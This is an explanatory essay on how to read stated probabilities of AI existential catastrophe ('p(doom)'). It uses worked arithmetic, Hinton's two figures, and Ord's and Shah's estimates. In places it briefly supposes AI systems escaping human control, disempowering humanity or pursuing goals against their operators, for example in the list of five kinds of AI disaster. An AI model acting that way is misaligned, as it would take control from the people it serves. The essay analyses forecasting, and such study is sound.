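# How to read a stated probability of AI existential catastrophe

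## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe can mean

People who build, study or worry about artificial intelligence often state a probability that it will cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or by a permanent loss such as disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer have any real say over their future. The probability is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Most readers encounter this probability as a headline figure, a single number usually quoted without its qualifications. Headline figures for well-known people range from below 1% to above 99%. Much of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but some of it comes from people answering different questions. The questions differ enough that one person with consistent opinions can truthfully give answers that differ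 several-fold.

### One forecaster, five answers

Imagine a forecaster who has thought about AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI system that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work). She holds these opinions:

- There is a 50% chance that somebody builds AGI this century.
- There is a 60% chance that developers and governments make a serious effort at safety.
- If AGI arrives and they have made the effort, the chance of existential catastrophe is 15%.
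- If AGI arrives and they have not, it is 40%.
- Without AGI, AI causes no existential catastrophe at all.

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose she also thinks the effort is equally likely in a century with AGI and in one without it.

Suppose an interviewer asks a forecaster how likely catastrophe is if AGI arrives and nobody takes safety seriously. She says 40%, an estimate she already holds for that case. A second interviewer asks how dangerous AGI is, without specifying whether people take safety seriously. She now has to account for both cases using the law of total probability, which means multiplying the chance of catastrophe in each case by the chance of that case and adding the results.

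P(catastrophe, given AGI) = (0.6 × 0.15) + (0.4 × 0.40) = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25

So she says 25%. Somebody else wants to know what will happen this century if no serious effort materialises. In half of those futures AGI never arrives and nothing goes wrong, so the answer is 0.5 × 0.40, or 20%. And if the question is just "will AI cause an existential catastrophe this century?", with nothing assumed, she averages over everything:

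P(catastrophe) = (0.5 × 0.25) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.125

That gives her an estimate of 12.5%. Then she learns that a colleague, whose judgement she trusts as much as her own, puts the same probability at 2%. She can find no reason to think her own estimate is the better one, so she gives the two equal weight and averages them to get (12.5 + 2) / 2, or 7.25%.

Her five answers are 40%, 25%, 20%, 12.5% and 7.25%. The largest is more than five times the smallest, although she had not changed her mind about anything until the lunch. If one newspaper prints the 40% and another prints the 7.25%, someone who reads both will reasonably conclude that the figures came from two people who disagree.

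Her third answer of 20% depends on AGI and the safety effort being independent. A serious effort might well include slowing AI development, in which case AGI would be more likely without it. If she put AGI at 60% without the effort, her third answer would be 24%. A real forecaster's opinions are often linked in this way, which is one reason nobody can work out the other figures from a headline figure alone.

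### How a one-off event can have a probability

All five numbers are probabilities of something that can happen at most once, which understandably bothers many people. On the frequentist view in philosophy, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens. For example, a coin has a 50% chance of heads because about half of all tosses come up heads. There is no such share to count for human extinction, because it has never happened.

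The numbers in this debate are credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. AISafety.info's explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it to an opinion about a sports match. Someone who gives a team a 20% chance of winning should be willing to bet against it at 4 to 1. She pays four dollars if the team wins, collects one dollar if it loses, and on average expects to break even. She can have an opinion about who will win even if the two teams have never met, and the odds she would accept show how strong that opinion is.

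A bet on extinction can't measure a forecaster's belief, because nobody would be around to collect, but she can still hold the belief. Comparing the catastrophe with a random draw measures it without a payout. If she puts the probability of a catastrophe this century at 12.5%, she is judging that her arguments make it exactly as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of eight balls. If she would find drawing the red ball more surprising than the catastrophe, 12.5% understates what her arguments support, and she should raise it.

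Credences have to be consistent with one another, so not just any number will do. Somebody who accepts the forecaster's five opinions and then gives 30% for the century has made an arithmetic mistake, whatever the truth about AI. People can also check a forecaster's record on questions that have been settled, where events she rates at 20% should happen about a fifth of the time. It is harder to judge how much a good record on elections and product launches tells us about an event without precedent. One can also look for a base rate by widening the class of cases to the extinctions of other species or to past causes of mass death, although according to AISafety.info there are good reasons to distrust the result.

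The figures are still imprecise. According to the same explainer, a person's number may drift with whatever is on her mind, even when she has learned nothing new. The second decimal place in 7.25% comes only from the division.

### Which evidence, and which futures

Two separate questions help clarify what a stated probability of AI catastrophe means. The first is whether the figure takes account of what other informed people think or only of the speaker's own arguments. The second is whether it averages over every way that things might go or only over some of them. Answering one question does not answer the other. Stated probabilities can also be sorted into what the speaker believes, what would follow if present trends continued, and what would follow if some condition held. This sorting catches the most common misreadings, but it conflates the two questions.

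A stated probability may or may not take other people's opinions into account. An independent impression, which many writers call the inside view, is what a person's own arguments imply before she adjusts for those opinions. An all-things-considered estimate is her credence given all of her evidence, including what other informed people think. For the question about the whole century, the forecaster's independent impression is 12.5% and her all-things-considered estimate is 7.25%. Strictly speaking, only the 7.25% is her credence, since it is what she believes after weighing everything. The 12.5% would be her credence only if she gave her colleague's opinion no weight.

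The adjustment can also raise the number. An answer of 60% from the colleague would have moved her estimate up to 36.25%. A well-informed person's disagreement is a reason to adjust because it is evidence of a mistake in one's own reasoning, even if nobody can yet identify the mistake. Equal weighting is a crude rule, and someone who defers seriously will consider many people and trust some of them more than others. It is still useful to record the independent impression, because averaging figures that people have already adjusted towards one another counts the same opinions more than once.

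Stated probabilities also differ in which futures they cover. A conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe given that something else is true, such as that somebody builds AGI. An unconditional estimate averages that probability over every way the future might go, including how people respond to the risk. The forecaster's 40%, 25% and 20% are each conditional on something different, and only the 12.5% and the 7.25% are unconditional.

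The colleague's opinions can be filled in to show that the two questions really are independent. Say that he agrees with her about the chance of AGI and about the chance of a serious effort, and puts catastrophe after AGI at 2% with the effort and 7% without it. His unconditional estimate then comes to 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.07), which is the 2% he gave at lunch. Averaging their answers line by line gives this:

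| Futures that the figure covers | Her independent impression | Her estimate after averaging with the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives, no serious effort | 40% | 23.5% |
| AGI arrives, serious effort | 15% | 8.5% |
| AGI arrives | 25% | 14.5% |
| No serious effort, AGI or not | 20% | 11.75% |
| All futures this century | 12.5% | 7.25% |

Each cell in the table is a truthful answer to a different question. Both independent impressions and all-things-considered estimates can be conditional or unconditional. A speaker who says "that's my inside view" is giving an independent impression, which identifies the column, but the listener still doesn't know whether it is conditional. If the speaker says only "assuming we get AGI", the estimate is conditional but could belong in either column.

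(The averages line up neatly only because the two of them agree on how likely AGI is. If the colleague had reached his 2% by way of a 10% chance of AGI and a 20% chance of catastrophe after it, averaging their figures for catastrophe given AGI would give 22.5%. Averaging everything else first and then dividing, 7.25% by 30%, gives about 24.2%. So "the average of what they think about AGI" is not even a well-defined number until somebody says in which order to do the averaging.)

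The three-way sorting does the most harm with its middle category, extrapolation. An extrapolation is an estimate of what happens if present trends and practices continue. A doctor who tells a smoker his risk of lung cancer "at this rate" is extrapolating, even if she privately expects him to quit. Her figure is a conditional estimate, as all extrapolations are, though extrapolation can look like a third kind of statement alongside belief and conditional claim. The problem is that when speakers leave the condition unstated, listeners fill it in for themselves.

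Suppose nobody is currently making what the forecaster would call a serious effort, and she says that "the way things are going" the risk is high. Her phrase may or may not assume that AGI arrives. If she takes rapid progress for granted as part of the trend, her figure is 40%. If she means only that the lack of effort continues, and leaves open whether AGI arrives, it is 20%. A listener who takes the remark as an unconditional forecast will compare either number with somebody else's 12.5% and wrongly conclude that the two forecasters disagree.

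*Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, an account of an interview with an AI safety researcher, reports Shah's estimate of a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe "without additional intervention". That phrase is also ambiguous, because Shah expects AI researchers to correct faults as they go along, and the estimate's meaning depends on whether those corrections count as an intervention.

The unconditional estimate already includes a guess about how people will react to the danger. If a run of frightening news raises the chance of a serious effort from 60% to 90%, the forecaster's chance of catastrophe given AGI falls to (0.9 × 0.15) + (0.1 × 0.40), or 17.5%, and her unconditional estimate falls from 12.5% to 8.75%. Her estimates of the risk with and without a serious effort are still 15% and 40%. Anyone tracking only her unconditional estimate might report that she had become less worried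 about the technology, when what changed was her opinion of how governments and companies would respond.

One proposed remedy is to split the number up. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post titled *Stop talking about p(doom)*, suggested giving p(doom | agi) and p(agi) separately, where the upright bar means "given". The forecaster would then report 25% and 50%, which multiply to 12.5%. This is clearly better than reporting only the product, because a listener who thinks AGI is nearly certain can replace the 50% with a different number. But the 25% is still an average over different levels of safety effort, and the listener can't tell how the risk varies with that effort or whose opinions went into either number.

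### The event and the period

The meaning of any such figure also depends on what would happen and by when. The term p(doom) specifies neither, and its history helps to explain why. The programmer Tim Tyler used it in comments on the forum LessWrong in 2009 and 2010, both times while arguing that people exaggerate the danger. In the earlier comment, he meant the end of the world in general, not AI in particular. Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, includes a November 2021 chat in which Rohin Shah used it in a parenthesis without explanation, as one does with shorthand. The term became widely used only in 2023, after the release of the language model GPT-4, when prominent researchers began to warn the public.

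People have used "p(doom)" to mean many different probabilities. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King 2024) lists several, including the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI arrives, or shortly after superintelligence arrives (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work). King estimated that there were about ten more. He wanted people to drop the term, which remains disputed, but his list is useful either way because each entry depends on a different question about the world. For example, doubting that present methods can lead to AGI is a reason to give a low probability of catastrophe in the next ten years, but not a reason to give a low probability of catastrophe once AGI arrives.

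The forecaster's estimate changes again if it is conditional on superintelligence rather than AGI. Suppose she thinks that AGI leads to superintelligence half the time, and that only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe. Then all of her 25% falls within half of the AGI futures, so her estimate conditional on superintelligence is 0.25 / 0.5, or 50%. Two people discussing such estimates can talk for a long time before either notices that one is assuming AGI and the other superintelligence.

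"Doom" can refer to very different outcomes. The forum post *Disambiguating Doom* distinguishes the deaths of billions, the extinction of humanity, and the loss of a significant part of the future's potential value. A plague that killed two billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A permanent takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if hardly anybody died. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects something like a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential if it makes recovery impossible. They count extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential outcomes. This agrees with the definition in *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's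 book on such risks, which a commenter under King's post quotes: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

In ordinary speech, however, many people take "doom" to mean that everybody dies. Another commenter under the same post illustrated the resulting confusion with an invented conversation. Alice says that her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humanity will probably lose control of its future. Bob, who takes doom to mean extinction, says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. He doesn't mention that he also thinks humanity is 95% likely to lose control, which he accepts for the sake of progress. Alice leaves believing that Bob considers loss of control unlikely. They agree almost completely on the facts but disagree about whether losing control would be acceptable. They never discuss this because, judging by their numbers, they seem to disagree about how likely it is.

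*Taboo P(doom)* raises a related worry, that extinction and disempowerment plausibly require different preventive measures and that one's starting estimates for the two should be quite different. A single probability covering both hides these differences. A reader of that post noted a smaller problem with the word "doom", which is that "the probability that we're doomed" can suggest the probability that nothing we do will help. P(doom) usually means just the probability that the catastrophe happens, as AISafety.info's explainer defines it. The forecaster's 12.5% includes futures in which people could have prevented the catastrophe but did not.

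A stated probability also needs to specify the cause. Some speakers count only AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, while others include people who deliberately use AI to do enormous harm. King observes that many also include nuclear war and climate change, so a person who mostly fears engineered diseases could state a high p(doom) and lead others to think she is very worried about AI.

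The period matters because a longer one contains more chances for something to go wrong. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the probability that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future. If a forecaster's other opinions are held fixed, that probability can't be lower than the one for this century, which can't be lower than the one for this decade. A probability "given AGI" also depends on when AGI arrives, because the world's state of preparation would be very different in three years than in sixty. A forecaster's 25% is therefore an average over possible arrival dates as well as over possible safety efforts.

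Suppose the forecaster assigns two fifths of her probability of catastrophe to human extinction and the rest to permanent disempowerment with survivors. Her probability that AI will kill everyone this century is then 0.4 × 12.5%, or 5%. Suppose also that she puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 10%, expects any catastrophe to follow quickly, and thinks an early AGI would be as dangerous as a late one. Her probability of an existential catastrophe within ten years is then 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5%, and her probability of extinction within ten years is 1%. That 1% and the 50% she gives on the assumption of superintelligence both reflect the same person's views at the same time.

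## Geoffrey Hinton's two figures

In 2024 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave two probabilities of existential catastrophe in a single answer, more than 50% and 10 to 20%, and explained why they differed. Hinton helped develop the neural networks that current AI systems use. He has won the Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. Journalists and campaigners have repeated both figures widely because of his standing, but they usually quote only one at a time.

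### The answer at METR

Hinton gave both figures while taking questions at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR posted the recording on 27 June 2024. About 38 minutes in, he says he actually thinks the existential risk is more than 50%, but that he doesn't say so because other people think it is less. He then offers "sort of 10 to 20%" as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". He adds that we have a good chance of surviving, but had better think very hard about how.

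The most natural reading is that "more than 50%" is his independent impression and "10 to 20%" is his all-things-considered estimate. But people usually say "I actually think" to introduce what they believe, and "I don't say that" could mean that he still believes the higher figure and, out of politeness, gives the lower one in public as a fair summary of expert opinion. In that case, he hasn't changed his own estimate in deference to others.

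If Hinton did defer by taking a weighted average of his own impression and everyone else's, he gave the others most of the weight. Even if all the others said zero, moving from 50% to 20% would mean giving his own impression at most two fifths of the weight, and moving to 10% would mean giving it at most one fifth. If the others averaged 5%, a result of 15% would mean giving it about 22% (0.22 × 50 + 0.78 × 5 ≈ 15). If his own impression was above 50%, its weight would be smaller still.

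Hinton presumably didn't do this calculation, and other ways of combining opinions imply other weights. Some forecasters average two probabilities by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. With equal weights, 50% (odds of 1 to 1) and 3% (about 1 to 32) combine to odds of about 1 to 5.7, or 15%.

### How each half travelled

The lower figure reached the general press in December, when The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported that Hinton saw a "10% to 20%" chance of human extinction within three decades. His answer at METR had included neither a time period nor the word "extinction", which is narrower than an existential threat. According to the headline, he had shortened the odds, but he had given METR the same range six months earlier. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* later repeated the 10–20%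 and the three decades, but omitted the higher figure.

Campaigners quoted only the higher figure. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (which argues the claim in its title), quotes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" and introduces it as one of "his personal estimates". That label is fair for an independent impression. But the quotation stops before he gives the lower figure, and it appears in a list with other people's probabilities, such as Yoshua Bengio's 20% and Dan Hendrycks's "> 80%". Readers can't tell from the list which people have allowed for others' opinions. *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, a list of references, also includes only the higher figure, taken from a post on X. *Experts are highly concerned*, an explainer on AI risk, gives both figures in one sentence, along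 with the reason for the lower one, which is that others disagree.

Separating the halves has also produced opposite accounts of whether Hinton has become more or less alarmed. According to *What Are the Odds?* (2026), a newsletter article, he said roughly 50% in 2023 and "recalibrated" to 10–20% eighteen months later. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese column from October 2026, he has moved from 10% in 2023 to 10–20% now.

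Hinton's answer at METR rules out the first story, at least for those two numbers, because he held both at once. The second fits his public statements better. In a CBS interview in March 2023, which the LessWrong post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* (2023) transcribes, he laughed and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent". He said it was "not inconceivable" and would go no further. The number he gives in public has risen since then, but that doesn't mean he came to find his own arguments stronger, because a figure that includes the opinions of everybody he knows will also rise if his friends get more worried.

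### What he has said since

According to reports of his interviews in 2025 and 2026, Hinton gave the lower figure, or one near it, for different events. Fortune reported that in an April 2025 CBS interview he warned that AI could take control of humans, which could happen without anyone being killed. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a session in which he estimated a 20% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within 20 years.

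Hinton's statement that drew the most attention was a comment on someone else's number. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. The BBC programme Newsnight asked Hinton whether he agreed. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that he replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and said "Yes" when the presenter repeated this back to him. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Calling an estimate reasonable commits a person to less than making it, and Hinton might have found 5% or 25% reasonable too.

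At a steady rate, a 10% chance in ten years would compound to about 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³), which is higher than Hinton's 10–20%. But he probably doesn't think the rate is steady. According to *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said in the same interview that he used to expect such a disaster in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. If the danger comes when AI overtakes people, and he now expects that sooner, his total could stay at 10–20% while most of the risk moves into the next decade.

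Later that month he again gave 10–20%, this time for "catastrophic harm". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at zero. In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, Hinton rejects this but describes his own range as more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate. That description is odd, because he once reached the same range by allowing for other people's views. His own impression may since have fallen to that range, or he may have been speaking loosely.

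Huang also complained that Hinton's number rests on neither science nor research. In a Guardian interview reported by DoNews, Hinton replied that he isn't predicting anything. He gives a number to convey that the risk is serious, and he pointed out that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. So the two men more or less agree that the figure is unscientific, but disagree about whether it is worth stating. Hinton's answer also gives some support to the second reading of what he said at METR, since someone who picks a number as a warning may not be reporting exactly what he believes. But he also told the Guardian that he doesn't regard himself as a "doomer" and that AI could still bring a bright future, according to *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026), on the Hungarian site 444. That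 fits 10–20% better than a figure above 50%, though it is compatible with either.

None of these reports makes his figures conditional on regulation, though he does worry about how it will affect the outcome. In 2023 he said that people would try to develop AI safely "if we're sensible" but that the political system made him doubt it, and on Newsnight he called for global rules and wondered whether governments would act in time. The figures are therefore best read as unconditional estimates that already include his guess about what governments will do, rather than as the risk if regulation is weak.

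### Why defer at all

The argument for deferring, often called epistemic modesty, persuaded the imaginary forecaster to move from 12.5% to 7.25% after she heard her colleague's answer. Her reasoning seemed sound to her, but it would have seemed sound even if it were mistaken, and his presumably seemed just as sound to him.

How far someone should move their estimate toward other people's depends on how reliable those people's judgments have been. Passengers defer to a pilot about landing because pilots land planes safely every day. Stock-pickers also have plenty of expertise, but most do no better than chance, so there is less reason to defer to them. Nobody has a track record of predicting whether a new technology will end humanity. This weakens Hinton's reason to defer to his colleagues and, equally, everyone else's reason to defer to Hinton, whose prizes are for work on neural networks,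 not forecasting.

Hinton says that people who see no danger at all, like Huang, have "a large financial interest" in not slowing AI down, which is a reason to give their opinions less weight. Also, "everybody I know" is not a random sample. It presumably includes LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and who, as The Guardian noted, has played down the existential threat. Someone who started from the same impression as Hinton but deferred to a different group of friends could end up at 3% or 40%.

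The argument for modesty is about what to believe, so it gives no reason to keep an independent impression secret. If everyone in a field defers before speaking, they can all misjudge what their colleagues think. If ten researchers each privately arrived at 50% and wrongly supposed that the other nine thought 5%, the weights worked out above for Hinton would lead all ten to announce 15%. Each would then hear nine colleagues say 15% and conclude that she had been right to defer because they were much less worried than she was, without finding out that all ten had reached 50% on their own.

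### Counting the optimists twice

Mixing the two kinds of figure also spoils averages. Say that three people have independent impressions of 60%, 9% and 6%. The average is 25%:

(60 + 9 + 6) / 3 = 25

Now the first person, being modest, works out this average for herself and reports 25%. The other two report their impressions. Somebody collecting the reports gets:

(25 + 9 + 6) / 3 ≈ 13.3

The estimate has almost halved, although nobody has learned anything, because the two optimists count twice, once through their own reports and again inside the 25%. The 13.3% gives the first person's original impression one ninth of the weight and each of the others' four ninths, where a fair average would give each a third. If the person at 9% had been the modest one instead, the reports would have been 60%, 25% and 6%, which average 30.3%. The average moves away from the original impression of whoever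 defers, because that impression gets less weight.

Deference doesn't change the average here if everyone defers in the same way. The three impressions average 25%, and so do three reports of 25%. Averaging causes problems only when the person doing it can't tell whether each report is an impression or a figure already adjusted for other people's views.

It gets worse if people repeat the exercise. Suppose the first person treats the others' unchanged answers as fresh evidence each time she hears them, and averages again. Her estimate falls from 25% to 13.3%, then to 9.4%, then to 8.1%, and eventually to 7.5%, which is the average of the other two answers and no longer reflects her own impression at all.

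A writer on LessWrong made the same point in 2026 with a crowd guessing the number of beans in a jar. One person writes down 1,000. A Nobel-winning expert is about to write 5,000, but sees the first guess and writes 3,000 instead. This is the right choice if only the accuracy of his own guess matters, but it lowers the average of the two guesses from 3,000 to 2,000.

The godfather is plainly Hinton, and people who defer to him can also double count. A commenter on the LessWrong question *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* calls him "the ultimate appeal-to-authority". Suppose a researcher he knows, who thinks the risk is 5%, hears that Hinton puts it at 10–20% and moves up to 10% out of respect. She is then partly deferring to her own 5%, which Hinton had already taken into account. If she wants to know what he can add to her own thinking, she needs the higher figure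 and his reasons for it. For someone who has no opinion of their own and wants a single forecast from him, the lower figure is better, as long as he really believes it.

### The man who asks to be entered at 100%

While arguing that people should stop trading p(doom) figures, the same LessWrong writer asked people to use 100% as his figure when calculating an average, which goes further than anything Hinton has said. He wrote that his p(doom) is 100% in the sense that he fails when he tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence arrives and things go well, without fudging or assuming a mysterious breakthrough. But he doesn't believe the figure, since he says that 100% isn't a valid probability and that his sense of doom goes down a lot when he keeps his own ignorance in mind.

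This writer draws the same distinction as Hinton but wants averages to use a figure with no adjustment for humility, whereas Hinton usually gives interviewers the figure that allows for other people's views.

He is right that an average should use impressions that people haven't already adjusted towards one another, but 100% is a poor choice of impression. Failing to think of a good outcome is evidence that good outcomes are unlikely, but it isn't proof, because people often fail to imagine things that then happen. He could know this about himself without asking anyone else. By the same rule, someone who can't tell a convincing story of how AI would kill everyone would have to go into the average at 0%.

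This matters when averaging estimates. If Hinton replaces the person at 60% in the example with an entry of 100%, the average of the three rises from 25% to 38.3%. The effect is larger if the averaging uses odds, because a probability of 100% has infinite odds. A single such entry among a hundred people brings the combined figure to 100%, unless one of the others gives exactly 0%.

A commenter under his post raised a different objection, that the writer had treated the outside view as coming only from other people's opinions. The commenter bases his own outside view largely on historical comparisons. He asks, for example, how much weight to give to what happened when humans met Neanderthals, or to whether the first governments to train standing armies avoided coups. Other people may use the same cases, so some double counting remains, but much of this is his own reading and judgement. The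 writer agreed that he had been a bit sloppy, but maintained that people should keep the different kinds of estimate separate.

The commenter's objection matters because many published "inside views" leave out more than other people's opinions. The blogger Liam Robins put his p(doom) at 3.38% in 2025, and *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins 2026) describes how it rose. For the original figure, he assigned probabilities to eleven claims, such as that AGI isn't coming soon, and calculated an inside view of about 37.5%. This seemed far too high to him, so he corrected for biases and for considerations his model had missed, which together divided the odds by about 17. Those corrections are his own evidence about how far to trust his model, so using the 37.5% in an average would discard something he knows. Using the 3.38% would be safe only if none of the cut came from considering other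 people's opinions. Somebody collecting such figures should ask each person for a number that includes their doubts about their own reasoning but leaves out everyone else's conclusions.

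## Toby Ord's and Rohin Shah's one in ten

Geoffrey Hinton's two figures look contradictory, although one set of opinions can produce both. Two people can also give the same figure while disagreeing about the risk. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in an August 2019 interview, both put the chance of disaster from AI at 1 in 10. When Shah compared their estimates on the assumption that somebody builds AGI, Ord's was about four times as high as his own.

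### How Ord gets to 1 in 10

A table in *The Precipice* lists Ord's estimates of how likely various things are to cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He gives 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence", which roughly means AI whose goals conflict with ours. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6.

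He explained the AI figure in a podcast interview, which Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, published as the book came out. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If we do, he gives us an 80% chance of coming through the transition still in charge of our future. That leaves a 20% chance of losing control, so:

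P(catastrophe) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

This is a shorter version of the multi-step product that another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, uses.

Ord relies on other people's opinions for both of his numbers. He has a degree in computer science and has followed AI for a long time, but he also supports the 50% with surveys of AI experts and of the public, which both give about that figure. For the 20%, he cites the people trying to align AI with human values, who find it extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful. His 1 in 10 is therefore much closer to an all-things-considered estimate than to an independent impression.

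Ord doesn't claim much precision. A caption in the book says each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means from about 3% to 30%. In the interview he went further and said 2% was "just not all that different" from his own 10%, because on a question this uncertain it doesn't take much evidence to move someone by a factor of five. He also thought people should respond to a 2% risk in much the same way as a 10% one.

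### Why it isn't the risk under business as usual

Ord's estimates include the chance that humanity starts to take the risks seriously, and he thinks that chance is good. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it is a misreading to assume, as many people do, that a figure like 1 in 6 describes what will happen if everyone carries on as they are. As AI and biotechnology mature, he expects near misses and signs of their power that nobody can ignore.

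Ord would put the total existential risk at about 1 in 3 if people mostly went on ignoring it. He compares humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thinks we will probably take one out, and could take out both if we made a serious effort. He has wondered whether 1 in 3 should be the headline figure, since it measures how much risk there is to remove.

The 1 in 3 covers all risks together, so AI's part of it takes some guesswork. The four largest entries in his table are AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made risks at 1 in 30 each, and a group of other man-made risks at 1 in 50. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 18%:

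1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98) ≈ 0.18

Doubling all four raises this to 33%, which matches his figure for business as usual. His estimate for AI alone would then be 1 in 5, or 40% given AGI. But he may think people will respond more to some dangers than to others. If the whole difference between 1 in 6 and 1 in 3 came from AI, the AI figure under business as usual would be about 27%.

Ord doesn't lead with a business-as-usual estimate, because he finds it hard to say what "business as usual" means. It could mean that trends stay at their present level or that they continue on their present path. If spending on AI safety were growing by 20% a year, the first would mean today's budget in ten years' time and the second about six times as much. A plain probability avoids this problem, since it is a best guess at the chance that something happens. But Ord admits that it is awkward too, because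 he has to guess whether people will follow the advice in his book.

### What Ord counts as unaligned AI

Ord told his interviewers that he isn't claiming AI is an extinction risk. He said an AI that went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone, because humans might be the most interesting thing it had access to. In that case, humans would survive for the AI to use but have no say over the future, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. The introduction to the same interview nevertheless refers to "Toby's estimate of unaligned AI causing human extinction in the next century".

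Ord also dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may be long before anyone dies. If we passed the point of no return in 2110 and the worst effects arrived in 2150, the catastrophe would still fall within his hundred years.

It is less clear which kinds of AI disaster the 1 in 10 includes. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum writer called MichaelA lists five candidates:

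- AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want;
- AI that is trying, but makes a catastrophic mistake;
- AI that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator;
- AI that gives humanity what it thinks it wants, when on reflection it would want something else;
- AI that has no aims of its own but destabilises something else, such as nuclear deterrence.

Ord's chapter is mostly about the first. He adds that "there are other threats too", and mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future that AI controls, but he doesn't say whether the estimate includes them. MichaelA sees three possibilities. All the AI threats together might come to 1 in 10. Some of them might come to 1 in 10 while the rest are negligible, although the rest would have to be very small, because Ord's table includes a risk of one in a billion. Or some might come to 1 in 10 while the others are substantial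 but aren't included in the estimate. In that case Ord's total for AI would be higher than the commonly quoted figure, and MichaelA says he might have reason to be more worried than the 1 in 10 suggests.

### Shah's three qualifications

The research group AI Impacts interviewed Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, about why he was fairly optimistic. Asya Bergal asked him how likely things were to turn out well by default, if people like the two of them did no extra safety research or similar work. He answered "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe" (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, 2019). He immediately objected that 90% sounded far too confident for someone who can't predict the future, then said it still felt more like 90%.

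The summary above the transcript qualifies the number in three ways. It is Shah's guess before he takes other researchers' opinions into account. It assumes no additional intervention from current longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the distant future, many of whom work on AI safety for that reason. And it is the chance that AI will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", which means pursuing a goal that brings it into conflict with us.

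Because of the first qualification, the figure is an independent impression, like Hinton's "more than 50%". Deferring to other people could have raised or lowered it. Shah later guessed that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its pessimism, might typically say about 50%. He also thought he was more worried than most people at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked.

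Shah's estimate includes a great deal of safety work. His main reason for optimism was that AI would improve gradually and fail in small ways before it failed in fatal ones, and that AI researchers would then fix the underlying problem instead of patching over it. He compared this to the research on fairness that followed once people noticed that AI systems were treating groups unfairly. The 90% therefore includes the work of ordinary researchers who fix faults for ordinary reasons. The phrase "without additional intervention" is ambiguous on its own, but here it does not exclude that work.

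He put the chance of doom much higher, at 70% or perhaps more, if AI jumped from below human level to far beyond any human within a week, though he trusted that number even less than his others. If his overall estimate was 10%, he could have given such a jump at most a one in seven chance, because anything higher would push the total above 10% on its own (0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1).

The third qualification excludes several things that Ord might count. In the interview, Shah described people gradually handing the economy over to AI systems that do everything better, until humans have little say in anything. He called this effectively an existential risk and said it still seemed totally possible. But it could happen without human extinction or deception by the AI, so his 10% doesn't include it.

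### What the retelling lost

In *Rohin Shah*, a short post introducing the interview to other researchers, Bergal reported a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". The post omits the first qualification. It keeps the second but leaves out the longtermists, so a reader can't tell whose intervention Bergal means. It also replaces extinction with a lack of safety, which covers far more.

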